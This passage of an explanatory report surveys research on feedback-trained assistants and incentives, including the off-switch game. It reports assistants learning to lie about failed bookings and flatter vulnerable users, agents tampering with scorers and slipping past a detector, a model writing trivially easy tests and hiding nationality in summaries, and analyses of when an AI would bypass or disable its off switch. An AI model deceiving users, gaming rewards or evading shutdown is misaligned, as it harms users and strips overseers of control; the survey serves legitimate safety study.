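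OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the previous version of the model over about a day. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials looked good.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. A long-term measure can penalize answers that users come to regret. But it also rewards an assistant for anything that keeps users satisfied over weeks or months, which could include changing what they expect from it.

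### Experiments with simulated users

Six months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested how far training on user ratings could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the assistant on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the new version. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings:

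- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence. The assistant learned to encourage them.
- In travel booking, the booking tool failed, but users could not see this. The assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave better ratings later in the conversation. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks.
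- In political conversations, the assistant learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In a second version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the assistant. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the assistant learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice, as the thumbs-up example predicts. This also happened when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

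Two remedies helped only in part. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The second remedy used another language model to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the assistant trained on them. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in the harmful models.

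Williams and colleagues programmed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. Their experiment is good evidence of how training on exploitable ratings affects a model, but not of how often real people give such ratings.

### Evidence from real users and raters

People tend to rate sycophantic answers highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI model. Participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

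Meta has tested using such reactions as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot users would mark with a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, giving hearts a small weight increased them by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. With triple the weight, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. Since only about 0.1% of answers originally got a heart, the larger gain is roughly three more hearts per 10,000 answers.

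The version with the larger weight also used "bye" in 2.8% of its answers, compared with 0.72% before, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation that went well, so answers containing a farewell were twice as likely as average to get one. The data did not show whether the farewell led users to give the heart or only coincided with it. The same problem arises when a recommender's data do not show why players buy a mace.

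*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chat models already in public use, reports similar biases. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer or the closing pleasantries rather than to clarifying questions. The developers concluded that predicted thumbs-ups were unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

Ranking does not remove the problem, however, according to Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They analysed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's preferences and then scores the assistant's answers. In an idealized version, training makes the probability of an answer y proportional to

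(original probability of y) × e^(β × score of y),

where β measures how strongly training pursues the score. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(β × score) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. To take invented numbers, suppose the assistant originally agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one. It will then agree 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2. An assistant that originally agreed only 1% of the time would reach just 7% at β = 2, so a model that is already sure of the facts is much less affected. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidates has a similar effect, which grows with the number of candidates.

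Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first reply. They used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. They also conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, as users always do when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because a rater who shares the mistake will mark down the correction.

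Other evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak on average. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgements. They measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid workers, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on competing answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, so agreement was appropriate. For mistaken claims about morals and relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment.

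These findings are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, who chose questions containing a mistake. A preference that is small on average can be large for some kinds of question, and training will amplify it there. But the differences between the collections also suggest that whether human ratings produce sycophancy depends partly on who gives them and what instructions they follow.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that giving a model a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models. This fits the idea that knowing the user makes it easier to please them. However, earlier conversation with a different person also increased agreement, so the models were not simply tailoring their answers to what they knew about the user.

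### Decoupled approval

Separating the action that is rated from the action that is carried out can weaken the incentive to influence ratings. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent draw two actions independently from its current decision rule. The agent carries out one and submits the other, called the query, to a supervisor. The supervisor scores how good the query would be overall, including its later consequences, and training uses that score to adjust the query's probability.

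In another invented example, honest work deserves a score of 1 and tampering with the scoring system deserves 0, but tampering adds 5 to whatever score the system records at that moment. If the score is for the action the agent carried out, tampering gets 5 and work gets 1. If the scores are instead for queries and the agent tampers 20% of the time, tampering adds 1 on average to every query's score, so work averages 2 and tampering averages 1. Work stays one point ahead however often the agent tampers, because decoupling has cut the path from an action, through the scoring system, to that action's own score.

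Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks recorded the agent's score, so an agent could change the recorded score by pushing the blocks. The table shows how often agents tampered and how many points they really earned. Policy gradient and Q-learning are two standard learning algorithms.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points earned |
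|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with scores the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

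The better decoupled agent tampered no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from it, and it earned about 7% fewer points. The detector backfired because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time without setting it off.

These results depend on an ideal supervisor, a program that the researchers trained on the true scores. A human supervisor would have to judge hypothetical actions far more often than is practical, since training took roughly 100 million steps. The proof also assumes that tampering changes the scores of all queries equally, so it does not cover what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves.

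That exception matters for chat assistants because a user must read a flattering answer to rate it, so the flattery can affect the answer's rating even when the answer is only a query. Decoupling would still help if an assistant put users in a good mood that raised their ratings of everything.

### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

Much of the improvement in the apple experiment came without decoupling. Agents that received approval for the actions they took tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, compared with 78% under ordinary training. Their training was myopic, which means it adjusted each action using only the score for that step, so it did not reward them for setting up opportunities to tamper later.

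Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a method on this idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximize the current reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", maximizes only

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step. Rewards from later steps do not count towards the current one, which cuts every path from an action through later events to the agent's payoff. The agent therefore has no control incentive on those events, although it still has one on the overseer's approval.

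Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy in a single answer. Of the four settings with simulated users, MONA seems best suited to the advice conversations, where the assistant gained by getting users to do something that improved their later ratings. In the therapy and political conversations, the assistant received its reward immediately, so there was no later reward for MONA to remove.

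In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was therefore high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better code.

In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example, by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did not learn to do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as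 they could be without knowing the nationality.

An agent trained with MONA cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. The size of this loss depends on the overseer's foresight, and perfect approval would eliminate it. They advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct.

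The method also requires the overseer to judge a step without seeing its results. When the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of the model would complete the loan task, the hidden signals returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) calls the choice of approval method an open problem, because approval that depends fully on outcomes would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

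In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed the opposite remedy for sycophancy, which is to show raters a simulation of what happens after the user follows the advice. This should expose pleasant answers that turn out badly. Farquhar and colleagues object that it also rewards the assistant for influencing the outcomes that raters see. They would rather have overseers judge answers before seeing outcomes, and find other ways to help them recognize bad answers.

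## Users who adapt to an algorithm, and algorithms that adapt to users

Users of a feed or a chat assistant mostly react to what it shows them. People who apply for a loan or a university place often know something about the algorithm that will judge them, and they prepare for it. For example, someone who knows that a bank relies on credit scores may open several credit cards to raise their score without becoming more likely to repay. Researchers call the problem of judging people who adapt in this way *strategic classification*.

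In the usual model, the institution moves first by deploying an algorithm. People then change their data to get a better result, and the institution judges them by the changed data. The institution therefore looks for the algorithm that will work best after people have adapted, which may differ from the one that best fits their current data.

Within a single application, however, the applicant moves first. The bank sees the form before it decides, so the observation arrow runs from the applicant to the bank. The bank leads only because applicants know its decision rule. The developer in the feed game leads in the same way, by committing to "always gripping" before the user sets a timer.

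### Speed of adaptation

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of moves depends on how quickly each side adapts. Suppose an email provider leaves a spam filter in place for months. Spammers then do best by writing whatever gets past that filter. But if the provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the clicks spammers get that week depend almost entirely on the retrained filters. The provider has become the follower because it adapts faster, and spammers now do best by writing emails that will get it to train a filter they can tolerate.

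Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who exploited a fast pricing algorithm in this way. The drivers logged off together, waited for the algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and logged back on once fares had risen.

In the formal model, the institution chooses the parameters θ of its algorithm, and the population chooses a collective change μ to its data. Each side's loss depends on both choices, and neither side knows the other's loss function. The population updates at a fixed pace. The institution can be *proactive*, updating more slowly than the population, or *reactive*, updating faster. In each epoch, the slower side moves once, and then the faster side updates many times.

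A proactive institution tries small random changes to its algorithm, lets people adapt to each one, and moves in the directions that reduce its loss. People need only be "no-regret" learners, who do about as well on average as the best single action would have done in hindsight. If the institution's loss after adaptation is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the algorithm's parameters θ, its average loss approaches the lowest it can achieve as leader. The bound on the remaining gap shrinks with the fourth root of the number of epochs, so making it ten times smaller takes ten thousand times as many epochs.

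A reactive institution retrains until it reaches its best reply to people's current behaviour. People then learn how each change in their behaviour affects their loss after retraining, and their average loss approaches the lowest *they* can achieve as leaders. This proof assumes that best replies are unique and that small differences in what people have seen cause only small differences in what they do next. Both results also require epochs long enough for the faster side to finish adapting.

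Zrnic and colleagues point out that people may also be able to choose how quickly they adapt. If both sides want to lead, each has a reason to update more slowly than the other, and the interaction might never start.

### When both sides do better if people lead

In the feed game, each side did better when it led. But Zrnic and colleagues found two standard prediction problems in which the institution prefers to follow and people prefer to lead.

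One is linear regression. The numbers below were worked out for this report from their formulas. A bank predicts an outcome by multiplying each applicant's score by a weight θ. Honest scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the outcome rises by 1 for each point of honest score, apart from random noise. Applicants can all inflate their scores by an amount μ of up to 2 points, which raises their predicted outcomes by θμ. Beyond the loss that noise makes unavoidable, the bank loses

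½[(1 − θ)² + θ²μ²].

The first term is the cost of giving too little weight to a useful score, and the second is the cost of being fooled.

If the bank moves first, applicants inflate by the full 2 points whenever the weight is positive. The bank expects this and minimizes its loss by choosing a weight of 0.2. If applicants move first, the bank's best reply to inflation μ is a weight of 1/(1 + μ²). Applicants then gain μ/(1 + μ²), which is greatest at μ = 1.

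| Who leads | Inflation | Weight on the score | Bank's extra loss | Applicants' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Applicants who move first inflate their scores less, because they know that more inflation would make the bank discount the score more heavily. If they could inflate by at most 1 point, they would inflate by the full point whichever side moved first, and the results would be the same.

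Whichever side leads has a control incentive on the other side's choice. When applicants lead, the incentive is on the bank's weight. If they had inflated by 2 points, the bank would have chosen a weight of 0.2, and combining that weight with their actual inflation of 1 point would cut their gain from 0.5 to 0.2. When the bank leads, the incentive is on the applicants' inflation. A weight of zero would give applicants no reason to inflate, and combining honest scores with the bank's actual weight would reduce its loss from 0.40 to 0.32. But the bank can make little use of this incentive, because every positive weight produces the same inflation.

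I would not lean on this example too heavily.

 

The result requires applicants to act together, as the drivers did. A single applicant barely affects the bank's retraining and so gains by inflating to the limit whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, inflation returns to 2 points and the weight to 0.2, as when the bank leads. The result also requires that the bank cannot subtract a constant from every prediction. If it could, it would cancel the inflation completely, whichever side moved first.

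The other problem is logistic regression, a standard method for sorting cases into two classes, in a setting where only people who belong in the negative class manipulate their data. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when people lead. In their simulations with a manipulation limit of 2, both sides did strictly better when people led if 10% or 50% of people belonged in the positive class. At 90%, or with a limit of 1, the order did not change the long-run result. They leave open which other problems behave like this.

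Fast retraining looks less attractive in a model with many competing institutions. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, let lenders set a low, medium or high bar. Qualified applicants can put effort into improving their applications further, while unqualified ones can either fake their data with little effort or improve with more. Strategies spread according to how well they are currently doing, so nobody plans for the other side's reply as a leader would. In the basic version, lenders tend to become strict, and qualified applicants spend effort proving that they are qualified. When lenders also tell rejected applicants how to qualify, the population can cycle: lenders relax their standards, faking spreads, lenders tighten their standards, and applicants start to actually improve. Couto and colleagues found that faster retraining can lead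 to states where faking by unqualified applicants prevails. Fast retraining therefore secures the benefits of following only if people also anticipate it and have some reason to hold back.

### Seeing an action and seeing a rule

An ordinary observation arrow means that the follower sees what the leader did. In strategic classification, people respond to the institution's decision rule, which determines what it will do in each case. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) represents decision rules as separate nodes, so that the graph can show who knows which rule.

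A small game from that paper shows why this matters. The leader chooses T or B, and the follower chooses L or R without seeing the leader's action. The leader gets 2 from T and 1 from B if the follower plays L, and 4 from T and 3 from B if the follower plays R. T is better for the leader either way, so the follower expects T. The follower prefers L against T and R against B, so it plays L, and the leader gets 2.

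If the leader visibly commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. If the commitment is hidden, the follower still expects T and plays L. The leader then gets only 1 from B, so it does better to stay with T and get its original payoff of 2. (The paper's text gives 2 as the payoff from the hidden commitment, but the payoffs in its game make it 1.) The leader has a control incentive on the follower's choice only when the commitment is visible, because otherwise that choice doesn't depend on the leader's rule.

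The difference between seeing the leader's rule and seeing its action is clearer when the leader randomizes. Suppose the leader commits to tossing a coin between T and B. A follower who knows about the coin but can't see how it lands can do no better than R, and the leader averages 3.5. A follower who sees the result plays L after T and R after B, and the leader averages 2.5, which is less than it would get by simply committing to B. Institutions that randomize also have to choose whether people see the result before responding. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) models an institution that draws a classifier at random and shows each person the one it has drawn before they respond.

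Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found that hiding a decision rule to stop people gaming it can backfire. In their model, people who cannot see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past ones, much as university applicants look up previous years' cut-offs. The weight on each past rule is multiplied by γ, which is less than 1, each round. While it learns, an institution that hides its rule can make 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as one that reveals it, or ten times as many if γ is 0.9. In other cases the multiplier is the largest number of different profiles that applicants could disguise as the same one.

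People keep adapting, but to a mistaken idea of the rule. Some change their data when it cannot help them, and the institution finds it harder to work out what they were like beforehand. The results describe the worst case for learning methods that don't randomize, and they assume that some rule would judge everyone correctly after people respond to it. An institution that already knew that rule could use it every time and make no mistakes, whether or not it kept the rule secret.

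### Raters who try to steer a model

People can also move first when a model is trained on human ratings. Sycophancy arises when an assistant's answers influence the ratings, but a rater who cares how the finished model will behave can choose ratings to influence the model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how developers combine their judgements.

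Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study k raters with different preferences. Each rater compares a fixed set of pairs of answers before training begins, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average value to the raters. The value of an answer to a rater is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that differ between raters. Raters choose by the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer a to answer b is

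e^(value of a) / (e^(value of a) + e^(value of b)).

A rater who values a 1 point more than b picks a 73% of the time, and one who values it 3 points more picks it 95% of the time. Raters can exaggerate a preference by expressing it more consistently than they feel it, or they can invent a preference.

In a two-rater example from the paper, answer a is worth ½ to each rater, while answer b is worth ¾ to one and nothing to the other. If both raters are honest, a wins because its total is higher. But the rater who prefers b can pretend to dislike the feature that the other rater values. Answer a then appears to be worth nothing to the dishonest rater, so b wins with an apparent total of ¾ against ½. The dishonest rater's payoff rises from ½ to ¾, and the honest rater's falls from ½ to 0.

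A strategic rater can do far more damage than they gain. Suppose every rater but one wants answer a, but so mildly that their combined preference only equals the strongest preference the method lets one person express. Answer b is worth nothing to them and almost nothing to the remaining rater. It also has a feature that nobody cares about. By claiming to care about that feature as strongly as possible, the remaining rater can make b win, gaining almost nothing while everyone else gets nothing. In this sense, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic rater can cause arbitrarily large misalignment in the worst case under one existing method, which adds up the raters' estimated preferences. The proof depends on one person being able to outweigh all the others, and it does not show how often real raters would want to misreport their preferences this way or know how.

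A method is *strategyproof* if a rater never gains by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By this theorem, when there are three or more options, a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between only two fixed options. In a version for randomized rules, a strategyproof rule must be a lottery over rules of these kinds.

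Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to anyone else. All of them have the same second choice, worth nearly 1 to each. Following any one rater produces a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would produce nearly 100. Choosing the rater at random, a procedure known as random dictatorship, is no better in this example. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example in studying strategyproof ways of combining preferences when the developer does not have to estimate them from noisy ratings.

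Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a partial remedy. They estimate each rater's weights separately, take the median weight for each feature, and choose a policy cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. For example, if three raters give a feature weights of −1, 1 and 2, the median is 1, and the third rater cannot raise it by claiming a weight of 100. The method avoids the 1/k limit because they assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently, which rules out cases like the one with 100 favourites.

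Even then, honest reporting is only approximately optimal, because errors in the estimates can let a rater gain by misreporting. The bound on that gain halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons, if the comparisons cover the range of possible policies well. Adding raters brings the median closer to the average preference but also magnifies the effect of estimation errors. Doubling the number of raters requires about four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part of the bound constant.

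## The off-switch game: the AI moves, then the human decides

Feed designers, strategic raters and loan applicants can all influence the other side's choice, but that choice still affects the outcome. An AI that can act on its own may be able to keep the other side's choice from having any effect by acting before anyone can stop it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built the standard model of this situation in *The Off-Switch Game* to test an argument that a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. In their game, an AI considering a single action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing human oversight, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action to a human and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the AI off.

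The action is worth U to the human, who knows this value. The AI does not, but its only goal is to give the human as high a payoff as possible. Both sides therefore receive the same payoff:

| | Human allows | Human stops |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts at once | U | U |
| AI proposes and waits | U | 0 |
| AI switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human's choice makes a difference only in the middle row.

### The game as a graph

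Drawn as a causal game, the off-switch game has a chance node U for the human's preferences, the AI's decision A, the human's decision H and a utility node for each side. Arrows run from U, A and H to both utility nodes. An observation arrow from A to H means the AI moves first and the human sees its decision. Another from U to H means the human knows their own preferences. No arrow runs from U to A, so the AI doesn't observe those preferences before it decides.

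A game tree would give the human a move only after the AI waits. The graph always includes the human's decision, H, but H does not affect the payoffs when the AI acts at once or switches itself off. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that trees sometimes suit asymmetric problems like this one better.

A path runs from A through H to the AI's utility, so the AI could have a control incentive on H. But suppose the human allows the action whenever U is at least 0, whatever the AI does. Then the AI can't change H, so it has no control incentive on the human's decision. It can still deprive the human of any say by acting at once. Disabling an off switch need not influence the human's decision, because it makes that decision irrelevant, so a check for control incentives on H alone would miss it.

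### The value of waiting

Suppose that the human is rational, which here means allowing the action if U is at least 0 and stopping it otherwise. Waiting then pays U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which we can write as max(U, 0). An AI that does not wait has to make one choice for all cases. It can act and expect E[U], or switch itself off and get 0. The value of waiting is therefore

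E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. The value is strictly positive if the AI thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

In an example invented for this report, the action is worth +6 or −2 with equal probability. Acting at once yields an average of 2, switching off yields 0, and waiting yields an average of ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3. Waiting is worth 1 more than acting, which is the average loss that the human prevents. For an AI that would otherwise switch itself off, the value of waiting is the average gain from actions the human allows. In general, the value of waiting is the smaller of the average loss prevented and the average gain allowed.

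An AI gains little by waiting for the human's decision if it is almost sure what that decision will be. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses Russell's example of an assistant that may book an expensive hotel for its user. If the assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely, booking without asking yields 10 on average and asking first yields 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the averages are 40 and 40.5.

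The value of waiting depends entirely on the arrow from U to H. If the human's choice were independent of U, the AI would get p × E[U] by waiting, where p is the probability that the action goes ahead. This can't beat the better of acting and switching off. In the +6/−2 example, waiting for a human who tosses a coin yields only 1. We can still fix the human's rule in advance and treat H as a chance node, as in the usual incentive analysis, but only if the rule responds to U.

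Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem in decision theory that says free information never has negative expected value. Neth replies that the theorem covers only agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. An AI designed to give extra weight to the worst case may sometimes refuse free information, and exact updating takes more computation than any realistic machine can do.

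The theorem also assumes that asking the human does not change their preferences, but Neth notes that a proposal might. This effect would add an arrow from A to U in the graph. The AI could then raise its payoff by persuading the human to want what it proposes, much as a recommender system can gain by changing its users' opinions.

### Why the AI has to be uncertain

An AI that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for the human's answer. Waiting yields the same as the AI's own best choice if the human is rational, and less if there is any chance that the human makes a mistake.

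Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, tested this with working machine-learning models. In their version, the human first tells the AI which options they prefer, and the AI estimates the human's utility function from these answers. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy answers each, an AI that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. AIs that also tracked their uncertainty deferred in some games, and the three methods of tracking it led to similar decisions.

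Learning can also remove the AI's uncertainty about what people want. Once it has learned everything it can, it may have no reason left to defer to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of fully updated deference, and Gleave raises it in a comment on Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022). "CIRL" is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI learns a person's goals by interacting with them, and "corrigibility" means willingness to accept correction. Losing the uncertainty is harmless if the AI has learned correctly, but an AI that is certain and wrong will ignore attempts to correct it.

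Designers can't solve the problem by making an AI as uncertain as possible, because it would then not know which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an AI that received a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences. The AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the quality of the estimate. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait for the human's decision but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

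The game also gives the AI no other way to find out what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because an AI with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide. In the +6/−2 example, an AI that could discover U for itself would get 3. Waiting for the human would not improve on that, and the AI would do worse if the human could make mistakes.

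### Humans who make mistakes

Suppose the human in the example makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

½ × (1 − e) × 6 − ½ × e × 2 = 3 − 4e.

Acting still yields 2, so the AI stops waiting once e exceeds ¼. The threshold is much lower for the hotel assistant that is 90% sure its user wants the booking. Neth calculates that the assistant books without asking if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%.

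The AI and the human share the same payoffs, so if the AI's beliefs are right, the human also does better on average when the AI acts without waiting in these cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch.

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To capture this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human allows the action with probability

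1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how noisy the human's choices are. As β approaches 0 the human becomes rational, and as it grows the choice approaches a coin toss. With the payoffs of +6 and −2, the AI waits until β reaches about 4.4. At that point the human wrongly stops a good action about 20% of the time and wrongly allows a bad one about 39% of the time.

They also assume that the AI's belief about U follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². The value of waiting is then

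σ² × (average slope of the human's rule) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the AI's best guess).

The slope measures how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. The subtracted term is what the AI would lose if someone overruled it just as often but at random. The AI does better by waiting when the human's answers carry enough information to make up for this loss.

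Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) found in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that the AI waits only if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). Doubling σ therefore quadruples the largest expected value at which the AI still waits, and doubling β halves it. The +6/−2 example has a mean of 2 and a variance of 16. For a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, the AI waits up to β = 4, close to the 4.4 found above. Agrawal and colleagues also found that AIs that would each wait on their own may not wait as a group if the value of their joint action is not the sum of the values of its parts.

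Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, do without both the normal distribution and the formula for errors. They treat a fallible human as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes replaced by its exact opposite. Five numbers then determine what the AI should do:

- p, the probability that the action is good
- G, the average value of the action if it is good
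- B, its average value if it is bad, which is negative
- r, the probability that the human judges a good action correctly
- q, the probability that the human judges a bad action correctly

Waiting yields

p × r × G + (1 − p) × (1 − q) × B.

(The theorem as printed has q in place of 1 − q, but the proof has it right.)

This formula separates mistakes that the single error rate e combines. In the +6/−2 example, if the human catches every bad action, the AI prefers to act at once only when the human also stops more than a third of the good ones. Waiting is still slightly better than acting if the human lets through almost every bad action but never stops a good one. Whenever the AI expects the action to be good on balance, an overcautious overseer weakens the AI's reason to wait more than an equally error-prone careless one does.

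Benavoli and colleagues object that it is strange to model a fallible person as someone trying to minimize their own utility. The objection matters little here because the human has only two options, and anyone who picks the worse one does what a minimizer would do. It would matter if the human had several options, since most mistakes would not be the worst possible choice.

Waiting also binds the AI to the human's answer, which is why Neth distinguishes deferring from learning. At an error rate of 2%, the confident hotel assistant gets slightly less than 40 if it must follow the answer, but 40 if it can listen and then book regardless. An AI with that freedom would be playing a different game, because the off-switch game gives it no decision after the human's at which it could disobey. Carey and Everitt (2023) add such a decision in their model of shutdown in *Human Control*.

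### An AI that gains from acting

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, attribute the original result to common payoffs and the AI's uncertainty. They also point out that the human in the original game knows everything the AI knows. To see what common payoffs contribute, suppose that in the example the AI, but not the human, receives a bonus b whenever the action goes ahead.

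Acting at once gives the AI 2 + b. If the human makes no mistakes, waiting gives it ½ × (6 + b) = 3 + b/2, because the human allows the action only half the time. The AI therefore waits only if b is at most 2. With a larger bonus, it gains even from the bad action, so it never benefits from being stopped.

In this case the AI bypasses a human who would have made no mistakes, and the human's average payoff falls from 3 to 2. Making the AI think harm more likely would not help. With a rational human, an AI choosing between acting and waiting compares the bonus with the average size of the loss when the action is bad, and the probability of that loss does not affect the choice. The confident hotel assistant, whose average loss from an unwanted booking is 5, would stop asking if its commission exceeded 5.

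When the AI has a private bonus, a lower rate of human error is also enough to stop it from waiting. With a bonus of 1, the highest error rate at which the AI still waits falls from ¼ to ⅛.

Economists usually assume that an employee's interests differ from the employer's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop this assumption because designers choose what an AI pursues, and they attribute the problem to the difficulty of specifying what people want. But a feed that earns money from clicks or an assistant trained on ratings may in effect have a separate interest, much like an employee working for a bonus, even if nobody intended it.

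### The price of asking

The examples so far assume that asking the human does not reduce the payoff. If asking reduces it by c, the AI waits only while c is no more than the value of waiting, which is 1 in the +6/−2 example. The uncertain hotel assistant would ask its user if c were at most 8, but the confident one would ask only if c were at most 0.5. Even a small c can therefore remove a confident AI's incentive to defer. Benavoli and colleagues show that an AI with no uncertainty never defers when c is positive, even if the human is perfectly rational.

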